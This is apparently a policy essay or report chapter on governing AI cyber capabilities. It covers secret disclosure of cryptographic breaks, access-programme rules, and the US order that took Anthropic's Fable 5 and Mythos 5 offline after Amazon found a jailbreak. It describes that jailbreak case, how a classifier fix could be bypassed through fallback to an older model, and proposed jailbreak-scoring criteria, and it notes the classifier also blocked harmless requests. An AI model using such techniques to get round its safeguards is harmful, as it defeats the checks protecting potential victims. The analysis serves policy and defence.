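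But early private notice does less good here than it does for an ordinary software flaw. When a researcher reports a flaw in OpenBSD, the maintainers can prepare a fix before anyone else hears about it. No single maintainer can fix a weakness in the mathematics of an algorithm. Each bank, hospital and software company that uses the algorithm has to replace it, so secret notice mainly protects the people who receive it. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They are keeping the discovery dates secret, so outsiders can't tell how much extra time the two companies have had to prepare.

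Secrecy also works unevenly, because skilled attackers can follow clues that the manager of a small hospital probably won't. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues that circulated that week. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a private briefing, advised people to assume that the weaknesses affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods that protect web connections. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's advice that the attack might concern a common type of elliptic curve. Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was "broken", though he noted that cryptographers use the word more broadly than most people do.

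### Who should decide the order of notice

The British response shows that even a close ally had little say. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he told journalists that questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". Whitehouse reassured the British public that criminals were unlikely to be able to use the discovery, but he wouldn't name the algorithms.

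The British and American agencies also gave different advice. The NSA wanted its most sensitive networks to accelerate immediately, while the NCSC kept its existing 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems but stressed that it wasn't optional. The difference may be reasonable, because the agencies were addressing different organisations and about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. But a British bank can't check whether it is reasonable without knowing what the weakness is.

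The NSA has the expertise to judge the discovery, but it also breaks codes to gather intelligence. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to use them. He offers no evidence that it did, and says only people with access to classified information could answer. But Ball's objection to letting spy agencies decide applies whether or not the NSA knew, since it could lose a source of intelligence when others change their cryptography. Soghoian thinks the government's process for deciding which software flaws to disclose favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics behind cryptography.

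The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets America's civilian standards for cryptography, so it has a better claim to warn civilian users. It made only one statement, late on 3 December, urging organisations to speed up their move but naming no algorithms. The statement didn't appear on the agency's home page or news pages.

Independent cryptographers could also advise. CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* reports that 21 of them set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group in late November. They plan to assess discoveries and advise on how to disclose them and whom to notify. They have the expertise and don't represent a company or agency in the group. But they have no legal power to see a secret finding, and Soghoian understands that those who know about this one have sworn to keep it secret. Experts who do get access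 risk losing it if they speak publicly.

Treating the attack method and the name of the algorithm as separate secrets would help. A hospital's software supplier doesn't need to know how an attack works, but it needs to know which algorithm to replace first. Naming the algorithm would show rival researchers where to search, so a short delay before naming it may be sensible. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. That is also a reason not to delay for long, since someone else may find the same weakness before most of its potential victims have been warned.

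A company could therefore notify NIST and CISA at the same time as the NSA, and ask for a decision within days on which foreign agencies to tell. People from outside the intelligence agencies, including cryptographers, should help set the date for naming the algorithm. Officials who wanted to postpone that date would have to persuade the same people again.

### Rules for granting and refusing access

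An access programme needs criteria that applicants can read before they apply. Anthropic explained why it favoured software that 100 million people might depend on, but applicants also need to know what security measures they must have. The criteria should let in some small defenders, or the largest organisations will keep getting the places. For example, a developer could reserve a fifth of its places for utilities and hospitals that serve fewer than 100,000 people, and let several of them share one security team.

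When the developer refuses someone early access, it should say why. If a utility learns that it was refused because its staff don't use two-step login, it can fix that within a week. If the developer has run out of computing power, the utility can join a queue. The developer needn't explain exactly how it spotted a false identity, since that would help other impostors.

A refused applicant should also be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 10,000 applicants, appeals restored access to 80 per cent of the 498 honest defenders but also admitted 10 per cent of the 45 attackers. About 398 defenders would gain access, and if each prevented $200,000 of damage, they would prevent almost $80 million in total. Between four and five attackers would also get in. If each did $5 million of damage, the total would be about $23 million,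 and the appeals would be worthwhile. At $50 million each, the total would be $225 million, and the appeals would do more harm than they prevented. While a model is far ahead of its rivals, a successful appeal should therefore lead first to limited access, such as permission to scan the applicant's own software under close monitoring.

Permissions should also expire, so that attackers can't take over forgotten accounts. A member might have to confirm its staff list and security every six months, with a warning a month before access ends. The restriction on everyone else should have an end date too. A developer could lift it after six months, or sooner if an equally capable model became free to download, unless the developer published new evidence that keeping other defenders out still prevented more harm than it caused.

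## Stopping or recalling a model

Taking a model away from people who already use it can do more harm than never giving it to them. A hospital that has built the model into its software may have to halt the work that depends on it while it finds a replacement, whereas a hospital that never had the model can carry on as before. New evidence of danger can still make a recall necessary, and somebody has to decide how strong that evidence must be. The US government made such a decision on 12 June 2026, when it forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline three days after their release. It did not publish its reasons, and it lifted the order 18 days later.

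### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and only vetted Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic told officials about the release several times beforehand and they did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon was an unlikely accuser because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

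| Date (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's export control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Anthropic has shut off both models for all customers |
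| 26 June | The department lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Jassy had also told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models worried him. The directive covered only Anthropic's.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. If a French engineer in Chicago used Fable 5, for example, the department could treat that as an export to France.

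The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, and it closed the service to everyone. An American address doesn't show that a customer is American, and a foreign passport doesn't show that the rule applies, because it exempts permanent residents. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). If 1 in 100 of a million American accounts had belonged to foreigners covered by the rule, keeping the service open would have risked 10,000 violations.

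The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so some of the people best able to repair the safeguards could have lost access to the model. The department exempted them two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5.

### What the jailbreak proved

David Sacks, the White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials said Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

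Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the demonstration the company reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. The company then tried to reproduce that code with eight other models, and all eight succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given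 her the report, so she wasn't a reviewer both sides had chosen.

These results are strong evidence that the marginal risk from that demonstration was low, but they don't show what a more skilled attacker could have done with the same jailbreak. Anthropic said that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An independent tester could have tested the officials' claim directly by using Amazon's jailbreak on harder tasks and comparing Fable 5's results with those of Mythos 5 and a weaker model. Neither side has published such a test.

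A test couldn't settle what counts as dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* distinguishes two standards. Under the first, a government can control a model only if the model adds something new. Under the second, it can control any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have that ability too. Anthropic relied on the first standard. An official told Axios that other models weren't security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set, which also sounds like the first standard. But the official compared whole models, while Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had released.

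To stop the jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a small AI system that blocks suspicious requests, and reported that it worked in over 99 per cent of cases. But Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. The repair therefore probably did little to limit attackers, although it gave officials evidence that Anthropic could respond to a report. It also blocked more harmless coding requests.

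### The officials' other reasons

The jailbreak can't explain why the government closed Mythos 5, because the model already had fewer safeguards and its users were vetted defenders who were supposed to have its cyber abilities.

The reported reasons for the export limits on Anthropic concern China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having Chinese ties. Anthropic's side said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Other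 news reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China.

According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. Jassy's call may therefore have prompted a decision that some officials already wanted.

Lutnick's letter gave another reason. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that he cited a danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* points out that he didn't mention the cybersecurity problem officials were describing in public.

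These reasons are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak by changing a safeguard and deal with a suspicious partner by closing that partner's account. Neither step would be enough if the danger was that any foreigner might pass the model to a spy agency. If a company doesn't know which danger led to an order, it can't tell what would get the order lifted.

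The earlier clash over military use of Anthropic's models made the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and Anthropic was still fighting that label in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This doesn't prove officials meant to punish the company, but the suspicion would have been easier to dismiss if the government had published criteria that applied to every developer.

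### The security experts' letter

On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the controls. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported more than 100 signatories by about 16 June, and the list was still growing. The signatories included heads of security companies, security staff at other firms and a few academics.

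In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, they made several factual claims:

- AI has made it much easier to find flaws and write exploits.
- Mythos-class models are good at this work but not uniquely good, and many of the signatories used other models for it every day.
- Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that security professionals joked about them on launch day.
- Other models, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the abilities in the research that triggered the order.
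- Chinese downloadable models were only months behind the best American ones.

The signatories were in a good position to make the second claim because it came from their own work. They introduced the fourth as "our understanding", so it is weaker evidence, though Anthropic's later tests supported it. Neither claim was enough to establish their conclusion that there was no "real risk", because the government might have had intelligence about attackers that they hadn't seen.

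The signatories disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI at all, but they set four conditions for any regulation. It should rest on scientific evaluations that industry and academics helped develop, and come from a democratic rule-making process. Officials should enforce it openly and fairly, give companies enough time to fix problems, and use it only as far as public safety requires.

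The second condition is impossible to meet during an emergency, so legislators or regulators would have to write the rules for a recall in advance. Officials could have met the other three in June by testing the claim that other models did the same, giving Anthropic more than an afternoon, and letting vetted users keep Mythos 5.

Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein notes that Amodei had called for a blocking power, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism, in an essay days before Anthropic lost its models.

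### The case for acting first

The best defence of the government is that waiting could have been worse. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the order as a conservative measure, in which officials stop a possibly dangerous export first and argue about the technical merits later. If a jailbreak does make a new kind of attack possible, attackers can use it while officials debate.

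Let p be the probability that a reported jailbreak is serious. Let L be the extra damage a serious one would cause each day, beyond what attackers could do with other models. Let C be the daily cost of suspension to users, including attacks that defenders fail to prevent. Suspension reduces expected harm while:

p × L > C

Suppose, for example, that L is $200 million and C is $5 million. Officials should then suspend the model if the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds 2.5 per cent. If they first estimate the chance at 10 per cent, each day of suspension prevents $20 million of expected damage and costs $5 million. If a test on the third day lowers the estimate to 1 per cent, each further day prevents only $2 million of expected damage and still costs $5 million.

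Weak evidence can therefore justify a short suspension without justifying a long one. Anthropic's comparison with other models could have changed the answer even sooner by reducing L.

Secrecy can be sensible, since publishing a working jailbreak teaches attackers to use it. Levin accepts in *What Anthropic’s Export-Control Shutdown Reveals About AI Governance* that a government could defend acting before it explains itself if a model had created a new danger well beyond what was already public. But that argument doesn't justify withholding the evidence from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem. The company said officials gave it only verbal evidence, and it had to work out which report they meant. The argument also doesn't explain why the government couldn't publish its criteria once the danger had passed.

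### The legal basis and its limits

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most American controls on civilian technology with military uses. It can avoid the delay of making a public rule by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of June's order was unprecedented.

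Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in Lutnick's letter. A 2018 statute lets the department place temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

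The regulation, which BIS publishes, names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers countries on two other lists. Lutnick's order applied to people from every foreign country. The government could argue that only a worldwide ban would work, because a Russian officer can pose as a Canadian accountant online. That is a reasonable practical argument, but the regulation doesn't clearly allow the department to ban people from countries outside those groups.

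It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, but the model's weights don't move. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

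The government could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because foreigners could copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this doubtful, because export law doesn't treat the finished form of a program as a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help people build or use controlled cyber weapons. That could support a ban on particular answers, but the order covered everything the models did, including helping a student with an essay.

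Lawyers disagreed about how strong the case was. Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. Three days later, Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground".

No quick appeal was available. Under the regulation, officials review licence applications "with a presumption of denial", so applying would probably have achieved little. *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code on export controls, exempts the department's decisions from the usual federal rules on public comment and court review. Courts can probably still hear claims that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that officials had exceeded the statute. But judges often defer to the government on national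 security, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week after the customer sued.

### What a recall procedure must settle

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked about the evidence, the warning Anthropic received, the standard for other models and who could restore access. A law could settle most of these questions in advance.

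A law on stopping or recalling models would first need a standard of proof. A reasonable suspicion of serious extra harm could justify stopping a model for a few days, for the reasons in the calculation above. Keeping it offline should require evidence that the harm is more likely than not, or that even a small chance of it is too dangerous to accept. The law should also say whether officials must compare the model with others already available. In June, officials had no published standard for stopping a model or for keeping it offline.

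Anthropic has proposed part of one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score a jailbreak on four questions:

1. How much more can an attacker do with it than with existing tools?
2. For how many kinds of attack does it work?
3. How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
4. How easily can other people find it?

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two, based on Anthropic's evidence. It would score high on both if it had unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities, as officials said. The scale can't resolve that disagreement, but testers can use it to decide what to measure. A public body should decide what score justifies a recall, because the companies drafting the scale make products that will be judged by it.

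Notice should be given in writing and include the evidence and a phone number that someone answers at any hour. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. Anthropic's side said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch within 15 minutes. A written record would settle such disputes, as well as the more important one over whether Amodei refused to fix the model.

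The interim measure should be the narrowest one that contains the danger. Officials could have ordered Anthropic to send all coding requests in Fable 5 to an older model for a few days. That would have annoyed programmers, but other customers could have kept using Fable 5. Officials could still suspend a model entirely in response to a universal jailbreak, or if the company didn't comply. For Mythos 5, they could have suspended any partner they suspected and left the others alone.

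Someone other than the accuser and the developer should then repeat the test. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body. Yet Anthropic says CAISI has tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought so before 12 June, it is hard to see how its assessment supported the order. The department hasn't published an assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether it did. Kessler also said the letter didn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

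An appeal should go to a person or panel outside the department, cleared to see secret evidence and required to decide within days. Customers as well as developers should be able to appeal. A hospital that relies on the model may have more to lose than Anthropic and may know about harms that officials have overlooked. The department could keep its interim measure in place during the appeal, but the measure should lapse if there is no decision by the deadline.

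Restoration needs a pass mark that a company can meet. Herrera and Nolan relay press reports that officials at first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. Even the repaired classifier isn't perfect. If it stopped exactly 99 per cent of attempts, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

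The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and that Anthropic doesn't close the account first. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. A sensible pass mark would therefore account for how much the answers help an attacker as well as how often requests get past the classifier.

The condition for restoring a model should also concern only the danger that caused its recall. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for joint research and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Some of that work had started before June, and much of it may be useful. But a company whose main product is offline will agree to many demands, and officials could use the next recall to obtain promises that have little to do with safety.

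Users remained uncertain even after access was partly restored. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of permitted organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lawfare reports that a loss of trust abroad continued after the controls ended, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free from the risk of US export controls. If customers respond by moving to downloadable models, future recalls will protect fewer people.

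### June under such a procedure

With these rules in place, the June case might have gone like this:

- **12 June:** The department sends Anthropic the Amazon report in confidence. It orders the company to move Fable 5's coding requests to an older model, and to suspend any Mythos 5 partner that officials suspect.
- **13 to 16 June:** CAISI tries the jailbreak on easy and hard tasks and compares the results with other public models. Both sides see its findings.
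- **17 June:** An independent reviewer hears from the department, Anthropic and affected customers.
- **19 June:** The reviewer ends or extends the order and publishes the reasons, leaving out the method and any secret intelligence.

CAISI is small and might need more than four days, but Amazon's report would have given it a specific claim to test. If it had confirmed Anthropic's results, Fable 5 would have regained coding after about a week, and most customers would never have lost the service. If it had found that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities, the reviewer could have kept the restriction, or shut down Fable 5 completely, until a fix passed the same test.

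## Dividing authority among institutions

A recall procedure like that one splits a decision among a department that makes an accusation, a centre that tests it and a reviewer who rules on it. Governments have split decisions about other dangers in similar ways for decades.

| Arrangement | Who estimates the risk | Who accepts it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Agencies that want to use a flaw or have it fixed | A board of ten government bodies | Mostly the same agencies, plus congressional committees that see classified reports |
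| US nuclear safety | The company that runs the plant | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | NRC staff and an independent advisory committee |
| British safety law | The employer | The employer, within limits that a regulator publishes | Inspectors and courts |
| US drug approval | The manufacturer, whose data officials reanalyse | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then each doctor and patient | Outside advisers, and safety monitoring after approval |

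### Voting on secret flaws

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a secret software flaw or keep it for spying and police work. Its charter gives seats to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, as well as the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA belongs to the Defense delegation and runs the secretariat.

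The board's members consider four kinds of interest: defence, intelligence and police work, commerce, and relations with other countries. They ask how many people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, whether users would install a fix, and whether spies could get the same information another way. If they can't agree, they vote. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to the National Security Council. Each year, the board reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret.

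The White House published the Vulnerabilities Equities Process charter in November 2017 under pressure. A group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked NSA attack tools, and technology experts were demanding more openness, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017) adds that critics blamed significant attacks on flaws the government had withheld. The best-known of these attacks was WannaCry, which disrupted English hospitals in May 2017. The Open Technology Institute's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) welcomed the release but called the process "highly secretive".

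The charter didn't remove the conflict of interest, since the NSA still administers a process that can take away the agency's own tools. The health department has no permanent seat, but it can join discussions that affect it. Agreements with foreign partners can also keep a flaw out of the normal process.

The yearly review would suit AI well, because a restriction that made sense in January may be pointless by June. But the board would struggle to decide flaw by flaw. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. If agencies used a model to find flaws at that rate, and the board spent ten minutes on each, it would need about 42 forty-hour weeks to review two months of findings.

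### Nuclear goals and engineering limits

In 1986 the NRC partly answered the question "how safe is safe enough?" by setting numerical goals. One was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. Americans then had about a 5-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so a plant could add about 5 in 10 million. The NRC set a similar goal for cancer deaths.

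Engineers can't easily design a pump to meet a goal about deaths, so the NRC also uses a technical benchmark that a reactor's core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The operator calculates the expected frequency of such damage from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and NRC staff review the calculation. The goals guide the NRC's detailed rules, and an operator gets its licence by meeting those rules rather than the goals.

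This resembles the proposal by Koessler and colleagues to set a limit on harm first and derive capability thresholds from it. In a cyber version, a model might be allowed to add no more than 0.1 per cent to a hospital's existing risk of losing its computers for a week. If that risk is 1 per cent a year, the model could add at most 0.001 percentage points. In a country with 5,000 hospitals, that is one extra outage every 20 years on average. The model in the earlier survey question raised the risk from 1 to 1.2 per cent, an increase 200 times the limit.

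The comparison also shows why a limit for each model isn't enough. If 100 reactors each just met the benchmark, the country could expect one damaged core a century. If 20 AI models each stayed within a limit of $1 billion of added harm a year, together they could still add $20 billion a year.

AI cyber risk differs from the risk of a reactor accident. Unlike a faulty valve, criminals study the safety system to find a way around it. A reactor stays where its owner built it, but users can download a model and change it after the regulator has approved it. A reactor operator can also use decades of records on similar valves, whereas an AI developer may have a few months of records on a model it is about to replace.

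### British safety law's three bands

Britain's Health and Safety Executive sorts risks into three bands. For a member of the public, it regards a yearly chance of death above about 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable in nearly all circumstances, and one below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, people may be asked to tolerate the risk only if the employer has reduced it as far as is *reasonably practicable*.

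In 1949 a court interpreted that phrase to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI developer $30 million a year and prevent $20 million of harm. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, the developer would have to adopt the safeguard, because it would have to pay anything up to $60 million. British law sets no fixed multiple. After an accident, a court may have to decide whether the employer did enough, and the employer has to prove that it did.

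The middle band would fill a gap in AI company policies, which mostly cover what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Under the British approach, a company whose model is just below the threshold would still have to keep looking for affordable ways to reduce the risk.

But the British test weighs the precaution's cost to the employer, while the main cost of a cyber safeguard may fall on other people. If the $30 million safeguard also blocked defensive work worth $80 million, adopting it would do more harm than good, so a cyber version of the test would have to count that loss. Employers also usually show that they have done enough by following established good practice, but an AI safeguard may be out of date before it becomes established.

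British inspectors can also stop an activity at once if it risks serious injury. The business can appeal to a tribunal, but the ban normally stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it. This is a useful precedent for recalling an AI model, because an official can act quickly and a tribunal can still overturn the decision.

### Drug approval and advice that doesn't bind

The FDA approves a new drug if the evidence shows that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The manufacturer runs the trials, but FDA staff can reanalyse the patient data themselves. The agency may also ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote.

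The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisers' votes. In November 2020, none of the 11 advisers on one committee agreed that the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, showed that it worked. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three advisers resigned. The advisers couldn't stop the approval, but their vote was public, so everyone could see that the agency had overruled them. Advice on an AI model would have much less effect if it were given in secret.

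The FDA can also approve a risky drug with restrictions, such as letting only certified doctors prescribe it. This resembles releasing a model only to vetted users. The doctor and patient still decide whether to use the drug, so the person facing the side effects can usually refuse it. A hospital has no similar way to refuse the risk that criminals will attack it with someone else's model.

Drug approval also moves more slowly than AI development. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the American and European systems. Even the FDA's faster reviews take about six months, which is roughly how long downloadable models take to catch up with the best closed ones. A developer may also change a model's safeguards every week, whereas a drug's chemical formula stays the same after the trials.

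### Licensing and liability

Licensing would let a government body decide whether to accept the risk, while liability would leave that decision to the company. The R Street Institute lists objections to both. Licensing can cause delays and costs that keep small companies out of the market, and a hastily written liability law could discourage innovation and attract people who sue mainly for money.

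Liability is weaker in cyber cases because victims often can't prove which tool the attacker used. In the invented hospital example, a model caused $40 million of damage a year and its developer expected to pay only 5 per cent of it. If that was because victims could prove the model's role in just 1 attack in 20, courts would have to award 20 times the damage in those cases to make the developer bear the full cost. Courts seldom award anything close to that multiple, and a catastrophic loss might bankrupt the developer before it paid in full.

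A third option, *tiered liability*, sets stricter duties where a failure could do more harm. R Street's example is a medical diagnosis system, which would face a higher standard than a system that chooses advertisements. But the same general-purpose AI model can do both jobs, so a cyber law would need to base the tiers on what a model can do or how it is released. A developer might face a much stricter standard for publishing a model's weights than for giving vetted users access to it. R Street warns that tiers can make the law less clear and can favour large companies.

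Licensing and liability can work together. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that following AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care. Otherwise, a developer that discovered a new danger after getting its licence would have less reason to act on it. But a developer that did take reasonable care might owe nothing to a hospital that still suffered an attack.

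### The Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, drafted by a Republican and a Democrat in Congress (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would define acceptable risk in federal law. It would require safeguards strong enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

This standard resembles the FDA's rule but sets no upper limit on harm. A model that adds $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm passes if it brings $2.1 billion of benefit. The standard also compares total benefit with total harm, so the release that would save large companies' customers $70 billion and cost small hospitals $60 billion could pass.

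Most AI-assisted hacking would fall outside the comparison because the draft, like the Illinois law, counts a cyberattack towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The draft counts help with a biological weapon even when a person is in charge, so it could treat help with hacking the same way.

The draft divides the work as follows:

- **Developers** with more than $500 million in yearly revenue choose their own risk thresholds and publish a safety framework. The Commerce Secretary may set thresholds and methods by regulation.
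- **Licensed auditors** examine these developers twice a year. They judge whether the safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the company followed its framework.
- **CAISI**, the government's testing centre, licenses the auditors. It must revoke the licence of an auditor whose approved models turn out to have inadequate safeguards.
- **The Attorney General**, and state attorneys general who choose to take part, can seek court orders and fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

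An auditor who learns that an earlier approval is no longer valid would have seven days to tell CAISI. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the auditor would have to say whether the response was good enough. This audit would be much stronger than the Illinois audit, which checks compliance. But the developer would still choose its auditor and could release a model without the auditor's approval. The audit reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

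The draft would also give CAISI $100 million a year for three years, at least ten times the budget Ball reported. But governments couldn't use what a company told CAISI as part of its general testing work to regulate that company. This might make companies more candid, but officials who learned of a danger from a voluntary test might have to find other evidence before acting on it.

The draft bill's rules on safety frameworks would expire three years after it passed, unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, so the rules would apply in full for about two years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would also override some state AI laws for three years, and one safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI.

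Parts of the draft have since become separate bills. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved one that would put CAISI into law. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would create a national system of audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

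Neither is law yet. By 17 September, House committees had passed 11 AI bills, but none had reached the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Speaker Mike Johnson said in television interviews that the companies were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Democrats will control both houses from January, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill could still face a presidential veto.

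### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a stronger role for government. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models.

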